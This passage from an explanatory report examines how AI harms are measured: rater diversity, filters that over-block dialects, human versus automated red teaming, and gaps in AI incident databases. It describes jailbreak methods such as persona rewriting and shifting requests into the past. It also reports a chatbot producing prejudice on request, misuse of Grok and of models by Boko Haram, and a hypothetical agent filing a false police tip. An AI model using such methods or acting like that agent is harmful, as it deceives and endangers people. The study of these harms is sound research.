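A skeptic can use the same figures to argue that demographics hardly matter. Overall agreement in DIVE was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the ratios were close to 1, so members of the same group disagreed with each other almost as much as with outsiders. In STAR, the flag rates of 45% and 39% imply that belonging to the targeted group explains only about 0.3% of the variation in raters' decisions. Predicting a single person's rating from their ethnicity would be little better than guessing.

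This is a good objection to treating one Black rater as the voice of all Black people. The make-up of a panel can still matter, because small differences add up over many ratings. A gap of six percentage points means 60 more flagged conversations in every thousand, and those may be the ones in which the insult was indirect. But the objection suggests that demographics are a crude substitute for the specific knowledge a developer often needs raters to have. A developer who wants raters to recognize an insult in Nigerian Pidgin would do better to test whether they understand Pidgin than to ask where their parents were born.

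DIVE probably exaggerates how much people disagree about ordinary images. Its images come from an existing collection in which people had tried to make image generators fail, and it gave priority to those on which earlier raters had been most evenly split.

The choice of images also affects a result in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis that compared the same ratings with those of five experts trained in safety policy. For 25% of the images, most of the experts said the image was safe while the diverse panel considered it unsafe. The two groups disagreed most over bias. However, when two images had equally divided earlier ratings, the researchers had preferred the one that most experts called safe and its original submitter called unsafe. They also used the higher of each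 panel member's two scores, which made the panel look more cautious. The experts probably do miss some bias, but 25% is not a fair estimate of how often.

A more varied panel can also see less harm than experts do. The experts considered many images violent that the panel did not. In DICES, a similar dataset of text conversations from some of the same researchers, the experts were more likely than the diverse raters to call something unsafe. A company that adds varied raters will probably lose some of its existing flags.

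### What a majority vote removes

Recruiting the right raters achieves little if a developer then keeps only the majority's answer. Suppose that an answer contains an insult that only one group recognizes. Members of the group, who make up 10% of raters, flag it 90% of the time, and everyone else flags it 20% of the time. A randomly chosen rater then flags it with a probability of

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27

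The chance that at least three of five raters flag the answer is about 13% if the raters are chosen at random and 99% if they come from the insulted group. Hiring more people from the same random pool makes the problem worse, since the chance that a majority of 25 random raters flags the answer is below 1%. This is another example of the internal-validity trap, because the larger panel measures the majority's opinion more precisely.

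A developer can avoid this by keeping every rating and reporting each group's results separately, or by letting the people concerned decide. STAR's third rater is a compromise. These arbitrators had to read both explanations and usually weighed them before giving their own reason, whereas a majority vote only counts ratings. Arbitration helps when one rater has noticed something the other overlooked, but it takes extra time and doesn't help if both raters missed the same thing.

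Weidinger and colleagues found that some raters dissented because they read the instructions differently, so a dissenting vote does not always express a minority's experience. Raters disagreed, for example, about whether a fictional story could break the rule, or whether the attacker was to blame for tricking the model. Developers should settle questions like these by writing clearer rules. They can tell these cases from real differences in what people find harmful only by reading the written explanations.

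Raters' explanations can also reveal harms that the rating form doesn't list. The DIVE form listed bias, sexual content and violence. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) read the 5,372 comments that raters had added and found many reasons that fit none of these categories. Raters mentioned fear more than any other emotion, 233 times. Nearly half of those mentions concerned violent images, but the next largest share concerned images rated as not harmful. One person worried about a picture of a child hanging from a rail. Others objected to distorted faces, or to red paint that looked like blood.

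Some of these comments are about poor image quality, which a developer can reasonably handle separately. But a safety team that looked only at the boxes would not learn about the child on the rail. The comments don't represent all raters equally, since a third wrote none and 14% wrote more than 20 each.

### When raters mistake a dialect for abuse

Raters can also harm people by marking harmless messages as offensive. If they do this to messages in a dialect, a filter trained on their labels learns to block that dialect. This over-blocking silences the people the filter is supposed to protect.

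The best evidence concerns African American English. Sabadin and colleagues review research from 2019 which found that filters trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were written in the dialect or by people who identified as African American. The raters were partly responsible. They were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. This fix is easy and works without changing who does the rating.

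It may not work on everyone. In a 2022 study in the same review, raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to see anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to see African American English as toxic. The finding also supports the skeptic's point about demographics, because these raters' beliefs were a better guide to their ratings than their demographic categories.

Over-blocking affects other groups too. Another study found that a widely used toxicity filter scored the accounts of many prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists, because it scored the queens' playful insults as real ones. In a 2021 test of four systems, each correctly classified slurs as harmless in only 18 to 40% of cases where members of the insulted group used them about themselves. The same systems made almost no errors on ordinary swearing, probably because their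 training data contained many harmless examples of it.

Sabadin and colleagues argue that over-blocking and missed abuse both occur because filters classify messages by their words rather than by what the messages do. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is harmless if a teenager writes it to a younger sibling about a surprise present, and alarming if an unknown adult writes it to a child. Making such a filter less sensitive blocks fewer harmless messages but misses more dangerous ones, and making it more sensitive does the reverse.

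They tested five openly available systems in 11 languages on pairs of messages that look alike but differ in purpose. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was less accurate than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between languages grew. One system made both kinds of error most often in the same language. These results show that the filters perform poorly, but nobody can yet check whether a filter built around behavior would do better, because the necessary test sets don't exist.

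Over-blocking also complicates the case for in-group raters. In STAR, they flagged more than outsiders did, but raters who know a dialect should flag less text written in it, because they can tell when it is harmless. A company that judged its raters by how much harm they found would reward them for the extra flags and penalize them for avoiding false ones.

### Whether programs can find harms that nobody listed

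Developers increasingly use programs to attack their models. On several benchmarks, these programs find more failures than people do, faster and for less money. Gaikwad accepts these results but argues that companies still need human red teams. Every benchmark contains a fixed list of harms, and searching that list more thoroughly doesn't reveal that a harm is missing from it. According to Gaikwad, noticing the omission usually takes someone who knows a place where that harm occurs.

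The argument relies on a comparison with cryptography. For about two decades, academic researchers judged the security of a system by its mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines and found that criminals had almost always exploited faulty software, badly installed equipment or careless procedures rather than breaking the mathematics. Researchers from other fields later showed that an attacker could recover a secret key by measuring how long a calculation took or how much current it drew. Automated code-breaking had kept improving but had not led to any such method.

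The comparison is less convincing for today's attackers. A code-breaking program is limited to its mathematical problem, but a language model has been trained on text about caste, Korean universities and much else that an American test author may never have considered. A developer could ask the model what a list of harms leaves out. It would surely suggest something, but it would take an experiment to show whether it would find what people in Lagos or Chennai would find.

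Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Teaming*, ran an experiment that comes close. They had GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, rewrite harmful requests from HarmBench in character, hoping to imitate the variety of human attackers. The characters were either experts in manipulation, such as a political strategist, or ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor. The table compares both types with an existing automated method that used no characters. A higher diversity score means the prompts share fewer words.

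| Character | Successful attacks | Diversity score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11% | 0.61 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 |
| Experts invented by the model | 23% | 0.62 |
| Ordinary users invented by the model | 15% | 0.67 |

The expert characters clearly made the attacks more successful. The gains from the mother and the yoga instructor are small enough that they could be due to chance, since each test had only about 2,000 attempts, many of them variants of the same request. GPT-4o also served as attacker, target and judge, so any blind spot it had would affect all three roles.

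Every attack started from an existing HarmBench request and risk category. The historical revisionist character succeeded largely by moving requests into the past, for instance to the 1920s, which is a new way to reach a harm already on the list. The experiment therefore supports Gaikwad's view of what automation does well, but it can't refute the claim that automation fails to extend the list, because extending it was not the program's task. Deng and colleagues write that their characters are far from real lived experience and sometimes stereotypical.

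Gaikwad proposes giving red teams two scores, one for how efficiently they search a given list of harms and one for how quickly they find uncatalogued categories of harm. Separate scores would stop a company from presenting a thorough search of an old list as proof that it had found everything. However, the second score would be easy to inflate. A team could split "insults" into 20 categories and report 19 of them as new, so an independent judge would have to decide whether a category is really new and whether it matters. Gaikwad's proposal would also require benchmark authors to state which languages, legal systems and settings their tests leave out.

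Once somebody has named a harm, adding it to a test is easy. Weidinger and colleagues point out that their instructions could target caste by replacing the word "race" with "caste", and programs could then produce thousands of variations. This suggests that people who know a harm could describe it and supply examples, while programs do the repetitive searching. For now, some practitioners find the tools disappointing. Of 15 red teamers whom Ren and colleagues asked about automation, 11 had high hopes for it but did not rely on the available tools.

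### Asking the targets of a stereotype to attack

Another advantage of programs is that nobody has to read abuse about their own group to write the attacks. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured how that work affects people. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans look down on these universities, which they call *jibangdae*, and the prejudice affects hiring, friendships and marriage. The American bias test BBQ has no category for this prejudice.

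Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT, express this prejudice. Together they made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 unclear. Many drew on their own lives. One private tutor had heard that parents in a wealthy area wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. He asked ChatGPT to imagine such a parent gossiping after an interview with a *jibangdae* graduate, and ChatGPT added, without being asked, that the tutor looked shabby and lacked confidence.

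The participants also objected to answers that an outsider might consider reasonable. Some answers treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised the graduate to work harder. The participants consistently judged these answers harmful because they placed the burden on the person facing discrimination.

The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show that insiders found more. In 37 of the attempts, participants told the chatbot to play a prejudiced character, and a model that follows such an instruction may not be prejudiced when it gives ordinary advice. The researchers, who work in South Korea, chose the category in advance. This fits Gaikwad's argument that local knowledge extends the list, but here the knowledge came from the researchers rather than the participants.

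The work distressed participants, who filled in psychological questionnaires before and after the task. Distress and negative feelings rose by about one standard deviation, which is a large change. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma against them, by 0.7 standard deviations. Their regard for their own group fell by about 0.5 standard deviations, but this was only just significant, and with six main measures one such result could easily be due to chance. Self-esteem and positive feelings did not change significantly.

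Five of the 20 participants reacted strongly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One participant explained why a machine's insults were hard to ignore: "When the AI speaks, it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Successful attacks could make participants feel both proud and hurt, and some were relieved when the chatbot refused to insult them.

Participants also valued the experience. Fourteen wanted more time for the task. In interviews, several described a sense of purpose, welcomed the chance to talk openly about a subject they usually avoided, and hoped their work would protect others. The evidence for these benefits is what participants told the researchers right after the session, whereas standard questionnaires measured the distress. Neither shows how participants felt a month later.

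The researchers took unusual care to protect participants. They warned applicants about the content, let participants stop at any time on full pay, watched for signs of distress, and offered a meditation break and free counseling. They also turned away seven applicants whose answers to a trauma questionnaire suggested that the task might harm them. That was the right decision, but people whom discrimination has hurt badly may be the most likely to be screened out, so such screening will tend to exclude some of those who know most about the harm being measured.

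Participants received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours. Red teamers at companies often have less support. Ren and colleagues report that red teaming falls disproportionately on marginalized workers, some of whom have to handle disturbing content without enough help from their employer.

Taking part also gives people little power over what happens next. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) observes that public red-teaming events let people evaluate systems companies have already built, but not shape those still in development. The Korean participants hoped their data would make AI fairer, but they did the work for university researchers, not for the companies whose chatbots they attacked.

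## Whose harms reach incident databases

Incident databases record AI harms that have already happened. The three best-known ones rely heavily on the news, so they mostly contain harms that a journalist heard about and thought worth publishing. Few of their entries come from Africa, and people who never learn that an AI system affected them are unlikely to appear.

### How the databases work

The AI Incident Database, a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, opened to the public in 2020. It started with links from two researchers and from Google searches, for which an assistant read the promising pages in the first three pages of results. Its editors advise users to treat it as representative of "public incidents", not of everything that goes wrong in the industry.

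Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, but only two editors process the reports. One of them, Daniel Atherton, is credited with 902 new incidents on the database's list of contributors, and the next named person is credited with 93. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what one person finds and reads.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask five questions about each report. Was there a specific event? Can they identify an AI system? Did the system help cause the event, meaning that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it? Did harm occur, or nearly occur? Does at least one source support all this? If every answer is yes, the editor writes a short description and adds tags for the developer, the organization that used the system and the people it hurt. Editors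 record allegations without deciding whether they are true.

Reports that describe no specific event go into a separate category called "issues". For example, a study counts as an issue if it finds that a lender's software rejects more women than men but identifies no actual decision. This rule keeps vague complaints out of the incident list, but it also makes harms spread thinly over many people harder to list as incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that some harms to society may be impossible to observe in any one person.

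The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, automated its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small OpenAI model filters out events that seem irrelevant. A larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) or neither. A third model uses three articles about each event to write a summary and add labels such as the country and the people affected. The OECD does not check whether the articles are accurate.

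The monitor collects articles for four days after an event. The OECD warns that the monitor is likely to record later articles as a separate event, so a scandal that stays in the news for weeks may count more than once.

The monitor may also use few articles in languages other than English. The OECD's *Event Registry data*, which describes the method used before November 2024, specifies 150,000 English articles a day, and the current description gives the same number without naming a language. The old system found 90% of the incidents in its validation set. This result is another example of the internal-validity trap, because the set consisted of sentences from the news and so left out harms that no newspaper reported.

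Automatic labels can also be wrong. *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence* (Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues, 2024), a Slovenian paper by people who helped build the monitor, reports a search for incidents in Slovenia that found two. The monitor had filed one of them, about Microsoft's carbon emissions, under Slovenia because an article said that Microsoft used more electricity than the country. One such error would hardly change the American total, but it made up half of Slovenia's entries.

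The third database is AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). Volunteers contribute entries, and people edit them by hand. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined 202 of its privacy and ethics cases from 2023 and 2024 and found that developers and the organizations using AI rarely disclosed incidents themselves. The paper also checked 20 entries without a privacy or ethics label and found that 12 fit the definitions anyway, so searching by label alone could miss many relevant cases.

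The same researchers report that AIAAIC contains most of the incidents in the other two databases. This is hard to believe of the OECD's monitor, which listed 12,883 incidents and hazards by the end of August 2024, when AIAAIC had about 620 entries for 2023 and 2024. But the databases draw on many of the same news stories, so a harm missing from one is likely to be missing from the others.

Labels also limit which victims a user can look up. The OECD's older system had one label for "minorities", so users could not search for harms to Dalits separately from harms to Hausa speakers. The AI Incident Database's *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms* describes an early analysis of harms that fell unevenly on different groups. Race was the basis of the difference in 30% of these harms, and sex in 19%. These figures may partly reflect which kinds of discrimination journalists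 look for.

### Four steps from victim to database

Suppose a lender in northern Nigeria uses software to score loan applications, and the software wrongly rejects a Hausa-speaking shopkeeper. For her case to reach an incident database, she first has to notice that AI was involved, although her phone shows only that the lender turned her down. She then needs someone to tell, such as a consumer group or a reporter interested in loans, and the story has to become public. Finally, a person or program that adds entries to the database has to find the story and be able to read Hausa.

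This table compares two invented groups. Each rate is the share of harms that pass a step, out of those that reached it.

| Step | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The victim notices that AI was involved | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The victim has someone to tell | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The story becomes public | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| An indexer reads the language | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| All four steps | 28.8% | 2% |

Out of 1,000 harms in each group, 288 from group A and 20 from group B reach the database. The groups differ by a factor of at most 2.5 at any one step, but across all the steps the differences multiply to a factor of 14.4. Group B could suffer ten times as many harms as group A and still have fewer entries.

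Improving only one step would still leave most of group B's harms out of the database. If indexers could read everything published in group B's language, the database would capture 4% of the group's harms instead of 2%. If instead group B's stories became public as often as group A's, it would capture 5%.

Harms sometimes reach incident databases even when the people affected didn't notice them. For example, a journalist who obtains a lender's records can discover a pattern that no rejected customer noticed. Investigative reporters helped expose the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. But such investigations only help people in countries where someone pays for them.

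The number of entries is also a poor measure of how many people suffered. The AI Incident Database has one entry for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, although it ruined many families financially and the government resigned over it. Paeth and colleagues discuss whether each family's case should count as a separate incident. A developer who ranked problems by number of entries would give the scandal the same weight as one minor car accident.

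### How much Africa is missing

*Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) reports that African countries accounted for about 1.3% of the incidents in the OECD's monitor and 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026. Most of these incidents were deepfakes (fake images, video or audio of real people), scams and fraud. Iradukunda attributes this to such harms being easier to discover than others, such as bad decisions inside a government office.

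The prevalence of deepfakes among recorded African incidents is weak evidence that other African harms are going unrecorded, because deepfakes are common in entries from everywhere. Since 2023, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined, according to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026). It is still plausible that deepfakes are easier to notice than other harms, since a deepfake has to circulate before it can mislead anyone.

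More than 1.5 billion people live in Africa, or about 18% of the world's population. Comparing 18% with 1.3% suggests that the OECD's monitor has only a fourteenth of the African incidents it should have. However, population is the wrong denominator, because people who rarely encounter AI systems have fewer chances to be harmed by them. The number of entries from a region is

entries = people × encounters per person × harms per encounter × share of harms recorded

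If people in Africa encountered AI a quarter as often as people elsewhere, they would have about 5% of the world's encounters. If each encounter were equally risky everywhere, the AI Incident Database's 4.2% would then be nearly proportional, but the OECD's 1.3% would still be far too low. If encounters in Africa were twice as likely to cause harm, perhaps because models are less safe in African languages, Africa's expected share of harms would be about 10%, and both databases' figures would be well below that.

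To tell which of these is closer to the truth, researchers would need to know how many people in each country use AI systems and how often. Chatbot companies can count their users, but many people encounter AI without using it, so researchers would also need counts of loan applications scored, job applicants screened and faces scanned, which lenders, employers and police forces could supply. To estimate the harm per encounter, they could review a random sample of those decisions or survey a random sample of people. Complaints would be unsuitable for this estimate because they pass through the same steps as the database entries.

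Africa's share is three times as high in one database as in the other. Both cover the same continent over the same years, so the difference must come from how the databases define, find or label incidents, not from exposure. One likely reason is that the AI Incident Database's editors search African news sites and fact-checking services.

### What the news covers

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, compared which AI harms the news stresses in different parts of the world. They collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in 27 countries. They used GPT-4o to identify the articles that mentioned a negative effect and to sort the effects into categories.

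About half of the 16,312 articles that mentioned a negative effect were about "societal" risks, such as lost jobs and political deception. A third mentioned legal risks and threats to rights, including discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 8.3% mentioned "content safety" risks, such as hate speech, sexual deepfakes and child abuse, and 1.9% mentioned environmental damage.

The table shows how two of the categories varied across five regions. The percentages refer to articles that mentioned a negative effect.

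| Region | Articles collected | Societal risks | Content safety risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North America | 20,322 | 50.9% | 7.6% |
| Asia | 10,413 | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| Europe | 7,081 | 52.2% | 11.5% |
| Africa | 1,693 | 55.6% | 7.6% |
| Middle East | 1,488 | 43.0% | 15.6% |

Outlets in Australia and New Zealand gave the most attention to legal risks and rights, at 38.3%. African outlets gave the least attention to the possibility of AI wiping out humanity.

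News coverage of AI harms looks surprisingly similar across regions, but this doesn't show that people everywhere face the same harms. Allaham and colleagues suggest that English-language media may have grown alike because they share ideas of what is newsworthy and because technology companies influence coverage. Newspapers in Hausa or Arabic might stress other harms, but the sample included none of them and no outlets from Latin America.

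The regional labels are also misleading, because Israel supplied 92% of the Middle Eastern articles and Nigeria supplied more than half of the African ones. The United States supplied 43% of the whole sample. Differences of a few points are not reliable either, because GPT-4o made many mistakes in classifying effects. When it assigned an effect to content safety, the researchers agreed only 58% of the time.

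African outlets published about 4% of the articles, which is close to Africa's share of the AI Incident Database. The database's editors may therefore be recording African incidents roughly in proportion to the English-language news that African outlets publish. If so, much of the loss happens before a story is published. The comparison is rough because the researchers could not read most of the articles they found, often due to paywalls.

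News interest also changes over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* found that the share of coverage given to some kinds of harm has shrunk. Reports of discrimination in the AI Incident Database fell in 2025. Journalists may have moved on to chatbots that encourage delusions, which were in the news more often that year, so a developer who takes the fall as a sign of progress could be wrong.

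### People without a feedback button

A rejected job applicant or a woman in a deepfake has no feedback button to press, because someone else was using the system. Public databases are therefore especially important for people like them, but they also find it harder to pass the first step toward getting their harms recorded there.

Even when databases record harms to people who aren't users, the entries can be hard to find. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for harms to workers among the 721 incidents in the AI Incident Database in August 2024. The database had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched the news reports for words like "hiring" and "workplace". The search returned 126 incidents, of which 57 were relevant.

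The OECD's monitor had a label for workers, and Ledford found 600 American incidents with that label from January 2023 to August 2024. But 35% of these were threats of future harm, compared with 25% in the monitor as a whole. Threats to workers were common in arts and entertainment and rare in agriculture. Farm workers may be safer from AI than actors, but actors also get press coverage much more easily.

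An AI system can also affect people who have no way of knowing that one was involved. In a hypothetical case, a company is testing an AI agent, a model that can act on websites by itself, and the agent sends a false tip about an unsolved murder through a police force's online form. The officer who reads the tip has no reason to suspect a language model, since people send false tips too. If detectives question an innocent person because of the tip, that person will know even less about where it came from.

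The developer in this example can find out what happened much more easily, because it can check what its own model did. As companies let AI agents act on other people's websites, more harms may be visible only in the developer's records. News-based databases will then contain them only if developers look for them and publish what they find.

Victims of sexual deepfakes usually know what happened, but they often have good reasons to keep it private. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* describes seven incidents from the AIAAIC database in which people used fake sexual images for harassment. All seven targeted children, and students made the images, which showed classmates and school staff. A girl in this position may tell a parent or teacher, who may handle the matter quietly to protect her. That can be the right decision for her, but it keeps the case out of the databases, so AIAAIC's seven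 cases are probably a small fraction of the total.

Databases can protect the privacy of victims who appear in the news. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to replace a private person's name with a general tag if readers don't need the name. But editors can use only public reports.

Private victims can also get a response when there are enough of them. In late December 2025, an update to Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, let users make sexualized images of real women and children. Booth cites an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. xAI then limited image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The abuse drew attention because of its scale, and a single schoolgirl's complaint would not have received as much. Under the AI Incident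 Database's rules, however, editors should not create a separate entry for every image, so harm to thousands of victims can be counted as one incident.

A database may record a harm without identifying the developer whose system caused it. Since 2023, more than a third of the incidents in the AI Incident Database have involved an unknown developer. News stories about scams often name the social network where a deepfake appeared but not the program that made it.

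### Attempts to widen the coverage

Until 2022, the AI Incident Database contained only reports in English. In *Multilingual Incident Reporting*, McGregor and Varela (2022) announced that the database would accept reports in 133 languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba, and translate them by machine. They offered the website only in English and Spanish at first, because they didn't trust the translations into less common languages. Even between English and Spanish, they found the translations understandable but "awkward and inconsistent".

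McGregor and Varela's announcement came too early to include figures on how translation affected coverage. Researchers could download the database and count reports by original language before and after August 2022. They would need to compare these counts with English reports from the same countries, because the spread of AI would have produced more incidents in every language anyway. Translation alone is unlikely to have a large effect, because it makes submitted reports easier to read but doesn't help the shopkeeper in Nigeria discover that software rejected her.

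The OECD plans to let people submit incidents directly and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. This would give some harms a way in without a news story. Most victims would still have to know that AI was involved, though a court or regulator can sometimes establish this for them. (Laws that require developers to report incidents cover only the most serious ones.)

Local monitoring could improve more of the steps. Iradukunda wants funders to support African researchers, journalists and civil society groups, and wants African governments to set up national monitoring. People who work locally can speak to victims in the victims' own language and ask a lender how it makes decisions. Iradukunda also argues that local monitoring would benefit other regions, since companies sell the same models around the world. For example, according to a July 2026 report, the terrorist group Boko Haram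 had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models to plan attacks and design weapons. Groups elsewhere could get around the same safeguards in the same way.

Nobody has published a before-and-after measurement of the effect of such monitoring. The higher African share in the AI Incident Database is consistent with the idea that searching local sources helps, but the two databases differ in too many other ways for this to be good evidence. A better test would be to fund monitoring in some countries a year before others and compare how many verified incidents each group reported.

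Effective monitoring would raise the number of recorded AI incidents in Africa even if AI became no more dangerous there. Atherton told Booth that growing media scrutiny already explains part of the worldwide increase. A government that judged its AI policy by the number of recorded incidents could therefore mistake better monitoring for policy failure.

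## Finding harmed groups from individual reports

One news story about a rejected shopkeeper isn't enough to tell whether a lender's software treats her whole group worse, but someone with a thousand complaints about the software might be able to tell by comparing the people who complained with the people who applied. But a group can file many complaints either because it suffers more harm or because its members complain more readily.

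### Shares of users and shares of reports

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting system for a single product, such as a loan algorithm or a vaccine. People who think the product has harmed them file a report, and the system compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the served population (everyone the product has dealt with, such as all loan applicants). A group that makes up 10% of applicants but files 20% of the reports is over-represented by a factor of 2.

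How that factor relates to harm depends on the group's report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports it files divided by the number of harms it suffers. A group that suffers 100 harms and files 30 reports has a ratio of 0.3. The ratio can differ from the group's reporting rate because it also counts false reports.

Let p be the group's share of the served population, h its rate of harm and k its report-to-incidence ratio, and let H and K be the rate and ratio for the whole population. Out of N people, the group files p × N × h × k reports and everyone together files N × H × K. Dividing the first number by the second gives the group's share of reports, s, and dividing that by p gives

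s/p = (h/H) × (k/K)

A group's over-representation among reports equals its relative risk times its relative reporting rate. If a group appears in reports at 1.75 times its share of the population, and no group over-reports by more than 25%, then the group's risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

The same formula shows that the method can miss a harmed group that under-reports. If a group has 1.8 times the average risk but reports half as often, it appears at 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 times its share. It then looks slightly better off than average, so a test for over-representation won't flag it. Collecting more reports doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of 0.9 more precise.

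An analyst who makes assumptions about false reports can also estimate how many people in a group the product harmed. Dai and colleagues give an example in which harmed members of a group report at twice the average rate for the whole population, and unharmed members report at the average rate. If the product harmed a share x of the group, the group's share of reports is 2x + (1 − x) times its share of the population. If that ratio is 1.5, then x = 0.5, so the product harmed half the group. But the reports alone can't confirm either assumed rate.

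### Testing after every report

Reports arrive one at a time, and an administrator wants to raise the alarm as early as possible. Running an ordinary significance test after every report would eventually produce a false alarm, because each test adds another chance of one. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which limit the chance of a false alarm no matter how often the administrator checks the data.

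The simplest version counts the reports from each group. After every report, it compares the group's count with a threshold, which is the number expected if the group were over-represented by the most that is tolerated, plus a margin for chance. The margin grows more slowly than the number of reports, so a group whose true over-representation exceeds the tolerated level will eventually cross the threshold.

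In symbols, t is the number of reports so far, n the number from the group, b the tolerated over-representation, m the number of groups and a the accepted chance of ever flagging any group wrongly. The test flags the group when

n > t × b × p + ½ √(2.07 × t × ln(m(2 + log₂ t)²/a))

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the served population, the tolerated factor is 2, there are 29 groups and the accepted error is 10%. The test then raises an alarm once at least 43 of the first 100 reports, or 275 of the first 1,000, come from that group. A less cautious version replaces the ½ with √(bp(1 − bp)), which is 0.4 here. It raises alarms sooner, but its guarantee is only approximate when there are few reports.

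A third version works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the next report will come from the group. Each report multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(x − bp)

where x is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it didn't, and λ is the size of the bet, which the program adjusts as it learns. If the group's over-representation is no higher than b, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever turning one dollar into 290 is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups and an accepted error of 10%, the test flags a group when its gambler reaches 29/0.1 = 290 dollars.

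Both formulas include the number of groups because each of the 29 tests could produce an error. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted chance of error equally among the tests. This requires few extra reports because the gambler's money grows exponentially. Doubling the number of groups to 58 doubles the target to 580 dollars, which takes only about 12% more reports to reach.

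Small groups take far longer to flag. Suppose two groups each file three times their share of reports, and the tolerated factor is 2. One is 10% of the served population and files 30% of the reports, and the other is 1% and files 3%. A betting test that used the best bet each time would need about 200 reports to flag the larger group and about 2,600 to flag the smaller one. Each group has to supply roughly 60 to 80 reports of its own, but only three in every hundred reports come from the smaller one. Its members are therefore harmed for longer, even though their risk is just as high.

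### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried the tests on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid vaccination in the United States. Researchers now know that the risk is highest in young men. The reports came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which takes voluntary reports from patients and mandatory ones from manufacturers and health workers. Dai and colleagues fed the reports into the tests in their original order and checked 29 groups defined by age and sex. The table shows how many reports each test needed to raise an alarm and the date in 2021 when it would have done so.

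| Test | Men aged 18–29, twofold | Men aged 18–29, threefold | Boys aged 12–17, twofold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less cautious count | 34 (February 22) | 70 (March 30) | 256 (May 10) |
| Cautious count | 69 (March 28) | 111 (April 20) | 530 (May 30) |
| Betting | 61 (March 23) | 80 (April 5) | 241 (May 8) |

All three tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. They flagged boys later, partly because regulators did not authorize a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May 10.

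This is a good result, but the conditions were favorable. The researchers knew to look for myocarditis, whereas in early 2021 a doctor had to notice the first cases and suspect the vaccine. Myocarditis also tends to cause chest pain, which sends people to a doctor who may be required to report it. By contrast, reports about pulse oximeters contained almost no sign of their bias, because the patients and nurses saw a normal reading.

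The researchers also had to estimate how many people in each group had received a vaccine. The government published separate figures for age and sex, so the researchers multiplied the two. They couldn't test for differences by race or ethnicity because the VAERS reports didn't include them. If the vaccine had been especially dangerous for one ethnic group, these tests could not have flagged that group, however many of its members filed reports.

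The second trial used real mortgage decisions but simulated the complaints. It covered about 183,000 applications that three large American lenders rejected in 2019. The researchers counted a rejection as a harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to their income, and looked for unusually high rates of such rejections in 115 groups based on race, sex and age. They simulated three patterns of complaints. In the first, the chance of complaining ranged from 90% for applicants with healthy finances to 10% for those with the worst finances. In the second, everyone complained. The third reversed the first, so most complaints came from people whom the lender had some reason to reject.

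The table gives the betting test's averages over 100 random orderings of the reports. The relative risk is the true value for the first group the test flagged.

| Who complains most | Reports needed at 1.2 times | Relative risk | Reports needed at 1.8 times | Relative risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
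| Applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

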